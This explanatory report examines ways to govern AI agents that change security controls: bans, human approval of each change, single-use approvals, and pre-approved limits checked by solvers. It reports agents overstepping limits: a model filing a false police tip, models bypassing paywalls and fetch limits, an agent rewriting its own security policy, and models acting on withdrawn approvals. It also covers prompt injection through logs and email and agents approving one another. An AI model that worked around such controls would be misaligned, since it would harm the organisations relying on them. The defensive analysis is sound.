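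A ban on changes that loosen security controls targets the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, but it needs an exact test for loosening. A change loosens a firewall if it allows any connection that the firewall blocked before. This test catches the swapped rules that let a hostile address reach the web server, because the firewall blocked that connection before the swap. A change loosens an audit log if the log stops recording any event that it recorded before.

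Ordinary permissions can't express this test. An account that can edit firewall rules can usually tighten or loosen them, so the organisation needs a policy check that compares the two sets. This is feasible for a firewall, whose rules are precise, but harder for a threat-detection rule, where a rewritten pattern may catch some new attacks and miss some old ones.

The ban also stops the agent from undoing its own mistaken blocks, because removing a block is a loosening change. If the agent blocks an address by mistake and cuts off a whole office, staff have to remove the block, unless the organisation gives every block an expiry time when the agent creates it.

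A ban on high-privilege roles is cruder and needs no analysis of individual changes. A role is a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to an account, and under this ban the organisation does not assign the most powerful roles to agents. How much the ban prevents depends on which permissions the remaining roles include.

The narrowest ban covers the agent's own permissions and logs, and the principle about constrained systems applies fully to it. The organisation still has to consider indirect ways around the ban. An agent may belong to a group whose permissions it can edit, or may be able to change the program that applies its configuration files. Two agents that administer each other's access could also both gain new rights while complying with the ban's wording. A safer ban forbids agents to change any agent's permissions or logs.

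### Routine operations and the systems that govern them

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents in delivery pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and release each new version of a program. It separates "data-plane authority", which covers local actions such as writing a patch or rerunning a failed test, from "control-plane authority", which covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. A bad patch damages one version of the program, but removing an approval gate changes how every later version reaches its users.

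Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and commercial tools, including those of GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. None let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or workflow definitions without human approval. The researchers chose representative examples rather than searching systematically, and they acknowledge that vendors' documentation may be incomplete or biased by marketing. Their finding is good evidence of what the industry considered prudent, but it does not show that letting agents make these changes without approval fails, because they found no system that had tried it. Requiring human approval is also a weaker restriction than a ban.

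Barnes and colleagues make two other observations that support a ban. First, none of the systems they reviewed had its own safety constraints that worked independently of the surrounding infrastructure. Safety came from permissions, policy gates and people who reviewed proposed changes. If an agent could alter those as well, nothing would be left to stop a bad action. Second, an attacker who can plant text in a log or an error message that the agent reads might also steer its behaviour, which they consider more dangerous when the agent can change the pipeline's governance.

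They also worry about small grants of authority that add up. An organisation might first let an agent write patches, then let it edit workflow definitions, and later let it adjust the thresholds for releasing software. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but together they move control over releases from people to agents. A ban sets a limit that nobody may pass without reopening the whole question. The paper presents this drift as an open research question and doesn't document a company where it has happened.

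The distinction is harder to apply to security controls than to delivery pipelines. For the manufacturer's network team, adding a firewall rule for a new supplier is routine work, and the governing system is the list of people who may approve rules, the checks each rule must pass and the change log's settings. For the developers of the ordering application, the firewall itself is part of the governing system. So an organisation has to draw the line separately for each agent, based on which controls limit that agent's work. An agent on the network team could edit the supplier's rule but not the approval list, while an agent that writes code for the ordering application could edit neither.

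### Enforcing a ban outside the model

An instruction such as "never change the firewall" is the easiest way to impose a ban, but it is unreliable. In one test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), its instructions barred it from signing in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police department's tip form with an invented sighting. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

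Most people would have understood that the list also ruled out false tips to the police. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger one might have understood this too, but a ban on changing security controls shouldn't depend on the model inferring what the list leaves out. The list named only the actions its writer had foreseen. The alternative is to make the forbidden action impossible for the agent's account, whatever text the model produces.

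Microsoft limits the powers of AI agents in Entra, its service for managing accounts and access rights. A feature called Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts. Microsoft explains that many powerful capabilities "assume a human administrator with careful intent", and that an agent with the same powers could delete users or change security settings at scale. Customers therefore can't assign agents such roles as Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. They also can't give agents custom roles, which might recreate a forbidden role under another name, or add them to the groups through which people can receive roles.

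The list of roles open to agents includes Security Reader but omits Security Administrator and Conditional Access Administrator, the role for managing sign-in policies. Microsoft describes the permitted roles as lower-privileged, though they include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. A SharePoint Administrator can change whether staff may share documents with outsiders, and relaxing that setting is a loosening change. Another permitted role, Customer LockBox Access Approver, lets its holder approve requests from Microsoft's support engineers to see the customer's data. Entra thus bars agents from high-privilege roles but leaves many security changes open to them.

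Programs can also receive permissions directly, without a role. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving a set of high-risk permissions for Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft's services, and even a customer's administrator can't consent to them. For example, an agent may be able to read every user's profile but not edit every user's account. Agents can't have a new role until somebody adds it to the list of permitted roles, but a new permission is available to them until somebody recognises the danger and blocks it.

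Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found in tests that Entra refused agents 97 of 1,041 permissions, but found no restriction on roles for resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Many of the accepted permissions are probably harmless, so the proportion is a poor measure of how strong the block is. The Azure gap matters more here, because a firewall that runs in Azure is itself an Azure resource, and a customer who wants to keep an agent away from it has to arrange that separately. Microsoft advises giving an agent a role only on the resource it needs, such as permission to read one store of keys.

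Amazon Web Services lets customers set a permissions boundary on the account of a person or program. The boundary grants no permissions itself, and the account can do only what both its policies and the boundary allow. If the policies let an agent read logs, edit firewall rules and create accounts, but the boundary covers only reading logs, the agent can only read logs, even if a hurried administrator later attaches a more generous policy. This works only if the agent has no permission to edit or remove the boundary.

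An organisation can also remove individual actions from the agent's tools. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends this where possible, so that an agent can search a system but not delete from it, or draft a message but not send it. This works when the tools are the agent's only way to act. Clinton warns that agents with a browser or a command line have more freedom, since an agent without a delete tool could still delete something through an engineer's browser. In that case, the account used in the browser must also lack permission to delete.

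Coding agents have an additional weakness because they edit files, and their own permission rules are often in a file on the same computer. An agent that can write to that file can expand its permissions with the same tool it uses to edit code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets an organisation's administrators install managed settings that users and projects can't override. That protection would fail if the agent ran with administrator rights on the machine, because it could then edit the managed settings too.

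Putting the limit on a different machine is safer. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, all traffic leaving the agent's environment passes through a proxy, an intermediary server that the environment cannot reconfigure or bypass. Clinton explains that the proxy lets traffic reach only approved destinations. An attacker who took control of the agent could not send stolen data anywhere else, and the agent could not add a destination to the approved list.

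### Agents that work around a restriction

An agent that isn't allowed to change a control can still find a way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude did this on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

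Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token for a dashboard of aggregate vote counts that the state of Georgia normally sells, and queried it without anyone's authorisation. Claude did not open or change any voter registration records.

No model rewrote a security control in these cases, but they are still relevant to a ban because they show models treating a restriction as an obstacle to a task. An agent that can't open the supplier's port might copy the supplier's orders through another server it can reach, which would defeat the firewall without changing any rules. A ban on changes needs to go with limits on what the agent can reach and monitoring for unusual routes.

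The report doesn't show how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave no number of incidents and no share of test runs, and that it investigated its own products. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Its response is more informative than the cases themselves. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A company that knows these models well therefore chose, at least for a time, to remove the capability instead of improving the instructions.

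In a better-known story, an agent did change a control. SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) reports that George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, described the case at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. A company had shared its security policy with an agent, which soon altered the policy so that the restrictions no longer stood in its way. Accounts differ, and SiliconANGLE doesn't identify the company or say whether the policy was a written document or a set of enforced settings. Kurtz told the story in a conference keynote, and CrowdStrike sells products for securing agents. The story illustrates the problem vividly but is poor evidence of how common it is. If it happened roughly as Kurtz described, the narrowest of the four bans would have been enough, since the agent needed only to read the policy.

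Agents can also get past a restriction by asking another agent for help. Anthropic runs an agent that assists with security incidents. It can read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it can't edit or delete anything or change permissions. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. Clinton recounts that during an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived, then asked a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

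Clinton takes this as a sign that the controls worked, because the one consequential step still needed human review. That is fair, but the review restricted the second agent. If the second agent could have changed production systems by itself, the limits on the first would have achieved very little. A ban therefore has to cover every agent that a restricted agent can ask for help.

### Objections to a ban

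Clinton argues that refusing requests to use agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees use agents without telling the security team. An engineer with forty firewall requests waiting might connect a personal agent to the management console under their own login. On this view, the organisation would face the same risk despite the ban, but its security team would have no record of what the agent did and no way to switch it off.

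The mechanism is plausible, and Clinton says people mostly go around security because the official route is slow. But the article relies on experience rather than figures, and its author works for a company that sells agents. The survey in which 82% of enterprises discovered agents they hadn't known about is consistent with the argument, but it doesn't show that bans were the cause, because enterprises that allow everything may also lose track of their agents.

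Supporters of a ban have two practical answers. The organisation can require anyone editing the firewall to first sign in again with a hardware key, a small device that the user must touch. That stops an agent from working unattended under an engineer's login, although it won't stop an engineer who touches the key whenever the agent asks. The organisation can also provide an approved agent that investigates requests and drafts rules, so engineers have less reason to bring their own. Clinton describes something similar at Anthropic, where compliance staff build their own agents on an internal platform the company can monitor.

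A ban on changes by agents also doesn't cover changes that people make on an agent's advice. Reporting on a March 2026 incident at Meta suggests that a person played a part in exposing data, though the incident is sometimes cited as a case of an agent doing so. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report, says that an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

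ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives a clearer account of what happened next. An employee followed the agent's wrong advice, and large amounts of company and user data became accessible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled". On these accounts, the agent's unapproved action was to post a message, and an employee made the change that exposed the data, so even a complete ban on agents changing security controls would have permitted everything the agent did.

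The same thing could happen at the manufacturer. If the agent drafts a rule that opens the ordering server too widely and the engineer pastes it in, the ban has put a person between the agent and the firewall without making that person check anything. Barnes and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers trust agents' work more than they should. The ban may even make the record worse, because the rule will appear in the log as the engineer's own. Attaching the agent's draft to the change request would record the agent's part in the decision, and the rule would still need the same impact analysis and testing as any other.

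A complete ban also slows defence. If intruders enter through the supplier's network at three in the morning, the agent can't close the port and has to wait for an analyst, which may give the intruders time to do more damage. The ban needn't extend to fixed automation, so a script reviewed in advance could still close the port if the attack matched its trigger. The response to an attack that nobody anticipated would have to wait. The narrower bans avoid most of this delay, since closing one port doesn't loosen any controls, rarely needs a high-privilege role, and doesn't change the agent's own permissions or logs.

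## The case for human approval of every change

An organisation can let AI agents propose changes and have a person decide on each one, instead of banning agents from this work. At the manufacturer, the agent would draft the supplier's rule, and an engineer with authority over the firewall would approve or refuse it. Software could then apply an approved rule immediately, without anyone retyping it.

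Supporters of this position want the decision to be made by a person who has to answer for it afterwards. An agent can explain its decision, but it bears no consequences if the decision was wrong. A person may also know things that the agent can't look up. For example, an engineer may have heard from the purchasing department that a supplier hasn't signed its contract yet. People and agents probably also make different mistakes, so a bad change is less likely to get past both.

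These advantages disappear if the engineer approves whatever the agent submits. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's wrong advice and personally made the change that exposed data, so having a person involved didn't help. The value of human approval therefore depends largely on what the approver can see and whether they can realistically reject a change.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs to see the exact difference between the current configuration and the proposed one. For a firewall, that means the new line and its place in the rule list.

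The approver also needs a prediction of what the change will do, since its text may not make this obvious. For a firewall rule, this could be a computed list of the connections it would newly allow. For a sign-in policy, Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who writes a script to simulate sign-ins that are hard to test by hand, such as one from a region where the organisation has no presence, and to show which policies would apply. The administrator also leaves the new policy in report-only mode for seven days, so that it logs what it would have done without enforcing anything. The simulation can cover cases that seven days of real sign-ins may miss, such as an accountant who signs in once a quarter.

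A reason lets the approver judge whether the change is necessary and whether a smaller one would be enough. The reason should cite something the approver can open, such as the supplier's ticket.

Reviewers must be able to refuse a change in practice as well as on paper. If approving takes one click but refusing means explaining to the sales director why a supplier is still waiting, most engineers will approve. A refusal also has to stand. An agent that can resubmit the same rule to one approver after another will eventually find somebody who accepts it, so each new approver should see the earlier refusals. If nobody answers, the change shouldn't go ahead. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends giving reviewers enough context and a defined time window, and logging each decision with the time and the reviewer's identity.

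Finally, the approver should be independent of whoever asked for the change. A breach of this rule is easy to overlook when an agent submits the request. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to open a port, then approves the agent's request. The form shows two names, but the same person requested and approved the change.

### Agents that approve one another's requests

An organisation could try to save the engineer's time by having a second agent approve the requests of the agent that drafts the rules. The two agents would have separate accounts, so the software that enforces separation of duties would accept this. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an August 2026 analysis by the company Kovrr, which points out that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

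An employee who wants to abuse a permission has to persuade a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt, but the right text may be enough to get an agent's approval. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the supplier's email and the drafting agent attaches the email to its request, the approving agent reads the same instructions. Two agents built on the same model may also share a misunderstanding. Using a different model for approval reduces that risk, and the six cyber agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. Under the position here, however, an agent's assessment is advice to the human approver and never counts as approval.

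Separating roles is more dependable when the agent has no influence over the other roles. Jing found that attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, down from 98.3%, when separate programs checked, carried out and audited an agent's actions and the operating system limited what the agent could do. However, the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

### Why approvers shouldn't be able to edit the approval rules

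An approver decides on one change at a time. The approval rules determine which changes need approval, who can give it and how long it lasts. If approvers can edit these rules, a single edit can remove the need for later approvals, and an approver who is tired of the agent's requests has a strong incentive to make one.

Some agents have an "Allow Always" button, which approves the current request and creates a rule for future ones. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a flaw in how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, handled such permissions. Permanently allowing one exact command in effect allowed the same program to run with other arguments, which can make it do something quite different. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw, but even a button that works correctly lets a user create a standing permission in the middle of other work. For security controls,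 a standing permission should require a separate request to someone who manages the approval rules and doesn't benefit from having fewer requests to answer.

### Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent is a commercial product that puts human approval into practice. Conditional Access is the part of Entra that holds an organisation's sign-in policies. According to Microsoft, the agent runs every 24 hours and looks for users, applications and AI agents' accounts added in the last day that lack a suitable policy. It also looks for policies that overlap enough to merge. It might suggest adding new staff to the policy that requires a second sign-in step, or blocking an outdated sign-in method.

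Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions for the agent's account. Ten only allow it to read information, including sign-in policies, users, group memberships, administrators' roles, device settings and audit logs. The other allows it to create policies in report-only mode. None allows it to edit an existing policy or turn one on, so it can't do either even if it misunderstands its instructions.

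By default, the agent can't create a policy, even in report-only mode, until an administrator approves its suggestion. The administrator then has to turn the policy on separately. A customer can change the setting so that the agent creates report-only policies by itself, and an administrator then approves each policy before it takes effect. An older Microsoft overview gives the opposite default, so customers should check the setting. Even in report-only mode, a policy that requires a compliant device may repeatedly prompt people on Macs, iPhones and Android phones to choose a security certificate.

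Changing an existing policy takes fewer steps than turning on a new one. In Microsoft's *Chat with the Conditional Access optimization agent*, an administrator discusses a suggestion to add 21 users to a policy and asks the agent to leave out an emergency account. The live policy changes as soon as the administrator selects "Confirm". For a new policy, the first "Confirm" only saves the report-only version, and a second one turns it on. An administrator used to the two-step process could therefore change a live policy while expecting another chance to stop.

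Microsoft gives the approving administrator good information. According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent*, the administrator can see the whole policy with the changes highlighted, download a list of the affected users and applications, and view a graph of the likely impact with a sample of real sign-ins. The agent also summarises how it reached the suggestion. The administrator can apply the suggestion, mark it as reviewed without applying it, hide it for 14 days, or add notes for colleagues.

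Approvers can't always see the evidence behind a suggestion, though. *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, explains that some suggestions draw on alerts from Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product. Only administrators with the Security Administrator role can open those alerts. Other administrators may still act on the suggestions, but they have to trust the agent's account of the evidence.

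Microsoft partly separates approving the agent's suggestions from configuring the agent. According to Microsoft, configuring the agent requires the Security Administrator role, while using it requires only the Conditional Access Administrator role. A company can thus appoint approvers who can't change the agent's settings. But those approvers can still edit sign-in policies by hand, and a Security Administrator can both configure the agent and approve its suggestions. Whoever approves a suggestion to add users to a policy also becomes the owner of a new group that Microsoft uses to add them. A group's owner can normally change its members, so the approver could later remove someone from the policy without a new request.

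According to Microsoft, the "Initiated by" field in the audit log shows who started the agent. That person may not have approved the change, so a company that wants to know who approved each change should record that elsewhere.

A company can keep it in ServiceNow, which many organisations use to manage change requests. In a preview feature, Microsoft lets the agent open a change request there for each suggestion, giving the type of policy, the people affected and the rationale. The agent then monitors the request and can implement the change automatically once someone approves it. This fits existing change management well, and an independent approver can handle the request. Before switching the feature on, a company should find out whose permissions the agent uses to make the change, since the agent's own listed permissions don't include editing live policies, and what happens if somebody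 edits the policy while the request is waiting.

### The five-phase rollout

For some new policies, the administrator has to approve the final text and also decide how quickly to apply it. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* covers report-only policies that apply to all users. The agent proposes five phases, starting with groups with little predicted disruption and ending with those with the most. It bases the order on each group's size, its sign-in volume and how earlier policies affected it.

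The administrator reviews the plan, moves groups between phases if necessary, and accepts it. Entra then creates a copy of the policy and turns it on for the groups in the first phase. The original policy stays in report-only mode for everyone, so it keeps collecting data about people the copy hasn't reached. At each phase the agent recommends going on or going back, but the administrator decides. The administrator can also declare the rollout complete, which applies the policy to all the groups at once.

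The rollout has two automatic safeguards. If the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, the rollout pauses, the policy goes back to report-only mode, and the administrator receives a report on why sign-ins failed. If anyone changes the policy's grant controls, which are the conditions a person must meet to get in, Entra cancels the rollout, so nobody can start rolling out a mild policy and then make it stricter under the same plan.

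The 10% threshold can miss failures that affect a few important people. Suppose a phase produces 1,000 sign-ins a day, and the policy locks out three administrators who account for 12 of them. Only 1.2% of sign-ins fail, so the rollout continues. The threshold also can't detect a policy that lets in too many people, because it counts only blocked sign-ins. That is reasonable for a tool that mostly tightens controls, but a company couldn't rely on the same safeguard for a change that loosens them.

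### Why an approval should expire and work only once

Circumstances can change between when a rule is approved and when it is applied. Suppose the engineer approves the supplier's rule on Monday, a colleague moves payroll data onto the ordering server on Wednesday, and the agent applies the rule on Thursday. The engineer might no longer approve the rule, even though the rule itself is the same. If the approval had expired after a day, the agent would have had to ask again. Circumstances can also change before an approval expires, so the approval should list the facts it depends on, such as what runs on the server, and become invalid if they change.

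A reusable approval can let the agent undo a later decision. The agent might open the port on Tuesday, and an analyst might close it at three the next morning because of an attack. The agent may then notice that the supplier can't connect and apply the rule again. If its approval is still valid, the firewall will accept the rule. With a single-use approval, the agent would have to submit a new request, and the approver would have a chance to hear about the attack.

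Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about failures of this kind in OpenClaw, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent then did, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. For example, Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, and OpenClaw let an approval for one machine authorise a run on another. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something had changed. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In another, OpenClaw carried out a queued action even though the operator had since tightened the policy that allowed it.

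The developers have fixed all 17 flaws. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, so the 17 provide little evidence of how common the problem is across products. They do show that a person can carefully consider the text on the screen and still authorise something else.

### A test of withdrawn and outdated approvals

The same study tested whether agents detect when an approval stops being valid. Five models worked through 18 tasks that involved reading records, preparing a change and writing it to a service. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent was given no signal in some runs, a notice in others, and a tool for checking the current status in the rest. The table shows how often each model completed the task with a change it was no longer authorised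 to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

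The high figures in the "no signal" column partly reflect the design. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not have found out about the change, so even a perfectly careful model would have gone ahead. The other 14 cases are more informative because the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT still completed 8 of these without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13, and Fable completed 6 of the 11 it answered.

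Notices helped a lot, especially with the three stronger models. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. The tasks were synthetic and each model ran each task only once per condition, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

An approval can lapse after the model has requested an action, so a better model wouldn't solve the whole problem. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In the version Santos-Grueiro tested, LangChain then carried out the action without checking whether anything had changed. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, all 28 attempted writes went through without valid authority. The model had no turn between the change and the writes, so it couldn't have stopped them.

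The system that makes the change therefore has to check the approval itself. In the study's design, the service that holds approvals issues a single-use pass for one exact change. The pass records the target's current version and an expiry time. The target system checks the pass and makes the change in a single indivisible step, so nothing can happen in between. The engineer's approval of the supplier's rule might last a day, but the agent would collect the pass only when ready to apply the rule, and the pass would expire after a few seconds.

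The protected systems made no unauthorised changes, but this was true by design because they applied the same rule that the study used to score them. The timing results are more useful. The whole exchange took around 50 milliseconds, and the study's general-purpose checker added less than one millisecond on average compared with simpler authorisation code. Both delays are negligible compared with the minutes a person needs to read a request.

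Passes have two practical drawbacks. If the engineer withdraws approval after the agent has collected a pass, the pass stays valid until it expires, so passes should be short-lived. And if a pass depends on the version of the whole target, every change invalidates the passes that other changes are waiting to use. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and 15 had to start again.

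That second problem would be serious for a firewall with one long rule list and several people editing it. The study found that tying approvals only to the relevant facts avoided refusals over unrelated changes. On a firewall, the relevant facts are hard to identify because a rule's effect depends on the rules above it. One solution would be to recompute the effect just before applying the rule. If the newly allowed connections are still the ones the engineer saw, the approval stands. Otherwise, the agent has to ask again.

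### Approving a whole plan to save time

Critics object that approving every change takes too long. Part of the delay comes from waiting for an approver rather than reviewing the change, as when a change board meets only once a month. An organisation can shorten the wait by naming an approver for each shift, setting a time limit for answers, and sending unanswered requests to a deputy.

Review time depends on the number of changes. Microsoft reported that its sign-in agent found an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month. If an administrator spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take a little over four hours a month, which most companies could manage. At the same rate, an agent that submitted 300 firewall changes a day would create 50 hours of review work each day. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals" and recommends human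 review only for high-risk operations.

Approving a plan can reduce the number of decisions without leaving any change unapproved. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its ordering server, and 40 suppliers' firewall rules have to point to the new one. Reviewing 40 separate requests at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and the approver would probably be skimming by the thirtieth. A plan combines them into one request that lists the 40 rules to remove and the 40 to add. A program can compute that, after all the changes, the same 40 addresses can reach the new server, no other outside address can, and nobody can reach the old one. The approver might check this in an hour.

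The approver of a plan also sees the combined effect of changes that might each look reasonable alone. But a wrong address is easier to overlook among 80 lines than in its own request, so the approver needs the computed summary as well as the list.

Approving a plan amounts to approving every change only if the plan lists every change. An instruction such as "Give suppliers the access they need this quarter" lets the agent choose the rules, so nobody has approved any particular rule. An organisation may have good reasons to grant such a permission, but it is then approving a type of change in advance.

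Plans also make outdated approvals more likely, because each step changes the conditions for the next. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, all five models requested approval for two writes to the same ticket at once. The first write changed the ticket, which invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain carried out the second write anyway in all five cases. A sound plan would specify the expected configuration before each step and give each step its own single-use approval. If the firewall doesn't match the plan at step 12, the agent should stop and go back to the approver. Microsoft's five-phase rollout similarly keeps a person involved, since the administrator accepts the plan once but still decides whether to start each new phase.

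None of this helps with an attack that nobody planned for. As under a ban, the agent has to wait for the analyst on call, who may need fifteen minutes to wake up, sign in and read the proposed rule. Waiting for approval is much harder to justify for an urgent change that tightens controls than for one that loosens them, because a delay in closing a port gives intruders fifteen more minutes inside the network, while a delay in opening one only makes a supplier wait.

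## The case for pre-approving changes within checked limits

People can also approve a type of change and its limits once, then leave each instance to a policy check. At the manufacturer, the head of network security might approve in advance any rule that lets a listed supplier send encrypted web traffic to the ordering server. The agent would draft each rule. A program outside the model would accept or reject it within a second or so, and engineers would see only the rejected rules.

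Supporters argue that pre-approval makes better use of an expert's time. An expert reading the thirtieth supplier rule of the day will probably skim it, but could instead spend an afternoon writing the limits and trying to break them. The program then applies those limits in the same way to every rule, and a persuasive justification makes no difference because the program doesn't read it.

Amazon Web Services has sold a check of this kind since 2023. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes a pipeline in which access policies that meet the customer's standards go on to deployment automatically, while developers revise the rest before deployment.

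### From a fixed procedure to fixed limits

A standard change is a type of change that somebody has approved in advance, normally with a proven procedure. An AI agent may do the same job differently each time, so the approval has to cover results rather than a procedure. People define which configurations the agent may produce, and the policy check compares the exact text of each proposed configuration with that definition.

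Whoever approves the limits accepts every change they allow. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that restricts what agents may do, acknowledges that the system can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Likewise, if an attacker tricks the manufacturer's agent into opening the port for the wrong supplier on the list, the check will accept the rule. The approver should therefore work out the most harmful change the limits allow, assume the agent makes it as often as it can, and decide whether the company could tolerate the result.

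| Limit to fix in advance | Example for supplier rules | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Adding or removing rules for encrypted web traffic | The agent could edit sign-in policies too |
| Target | From addresses on the purchasing department's list to the ordering server | The agent could open the payroll server |
| Size | One address per rule, and at most 60 such rules in force | One rule could admit a whole network |
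| Rate | Five new rules a day | A faulty agent could use the whole allowance in a minute |
| Duration | Each rule lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it | Rules for former suppliers would pile up |
| Expiry | The pre-approval ends after six months | The limits would outlast the reasons for them |

The limits also have to make sense together. Adding five rules a day, each lasting 90 days, would allow 450 active rules at once, so the cap of 60 matters more than the daily rate and could be reached in 12 days.

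The check needs data that the agent can't alter. If the agent can add addresses to the purchasing department's list, the limit on targets is worthless. A daily limit is also worthless if the agent keeps the count itself.

### The formula for new access

A program can easily count rules and compare dates. Checking what a change permits is harder, because the effect of one statement in a policy depends on the others.

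An access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. A request consists of who is asking, what they want to do and which resource they want to do it to. Let Allow(P) be the set of all requests that policy P permits. A new policy adds no access if

Allow(new) − Allow(old) = ∅

The minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second, leaving every request that the new policy permits and the old one refuses. If nothing remains (∅ is the empty set), the edit has not loosened the policy.

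A program can't find this out by trying requests one at a time, because a policy that covers every file in a folder covers an unlimited number of possible file names. AWS observes that most development teams test individual cases, such as whether Alice can view a particular document, which catches only the obvious faults.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, using built-in rules about things such as text and numbers. The policy check translates both policies into formulas and has the solver look for a request that the new policy permits but the old one does not. The solver can do this without listing every request. For example, it can reason about all names that begin with "orders/" without going through them one by one.

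If the solver finds such a request, the edit adds access, and the request is an example of the added access. If the solver proves that none exists, the edit adds no access for any request the formulas can describe, including requests that nobody thought to test. If the solver runs out of time, it has proved nothing, so a careful check treats that as a failure.

### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer keeps its order files in a folder called orders/, under a policy with three statements:

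1. Allow buyers to read and change every file in orders/.
2. Allow suppliers to read every file in orders/.
3. Deny suppliers all access to orders/prices.

As in AWS, a deny statement overrides any allow statement, the order of the statements doesn't matter, and the system refuses any request that no statement allows.

In edit A, the agent replaces statements 2 and 3 with a single new one, which allows suppliers to read orders/schedule. The edit passes because it allows no new requests, even though it removes a deny statement. The buyers' statement is unchanged, so any new access would have to come from the new statement. That statement permits only a supplier reading orders/schedule, which the old statement 2 already permitted and the old statement 3 didn't deny.

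In edit B, the company starts a new price file called orders/prices-2027, and the agent changes statement 3 to protect the new file instead of the old one. The edited policy lets a supplier read the old file, orders/prices, because statement 2 allows the request and statement 3 no longer denies it. The difference between the two sets contains that one request, so edit B fails even though it looks like routine maintenance.

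| Request | Old policy | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reads orders/schedule | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Supplier reads orders/prices | Refused | Refused | **Permitted** |
| Supplier reads orders/prices-2027 | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Supplier reads any other order file | Permitted | Refused | Permitted |
| Buyer reads or changes any order file | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

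The agent can repair edit B by denying suppliers access to both price files. The edit then passes and also closes a gap in the old policy, which would have let suppliers read the new prices.

### Comparing a change with a ceiling

The supplier's firewall rule would always fail a comparison with the previous rules, since its whole purpose is to permit something new. To pre-approve a loosening change, people have to write a ceiling, a policy that permits the most they are willing to let the agent permit. The check then becomes

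Allow(new) − Allow(ceiling) = ∅

For the manufacturer's firewall, the ceiling would contain every connection that the current rules permit, plus encrypted web traffic from listed suppliers to the ordering server. A rule for one listed supplier passes. If the agent opens the server to the whole internet, the solver will find an address that isn't on the list, and the rule fails. The method works for network rules as well as for files and accounts. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues mention an earlier tool, SecGuru, that compares rules for network connections with the same type of solver.

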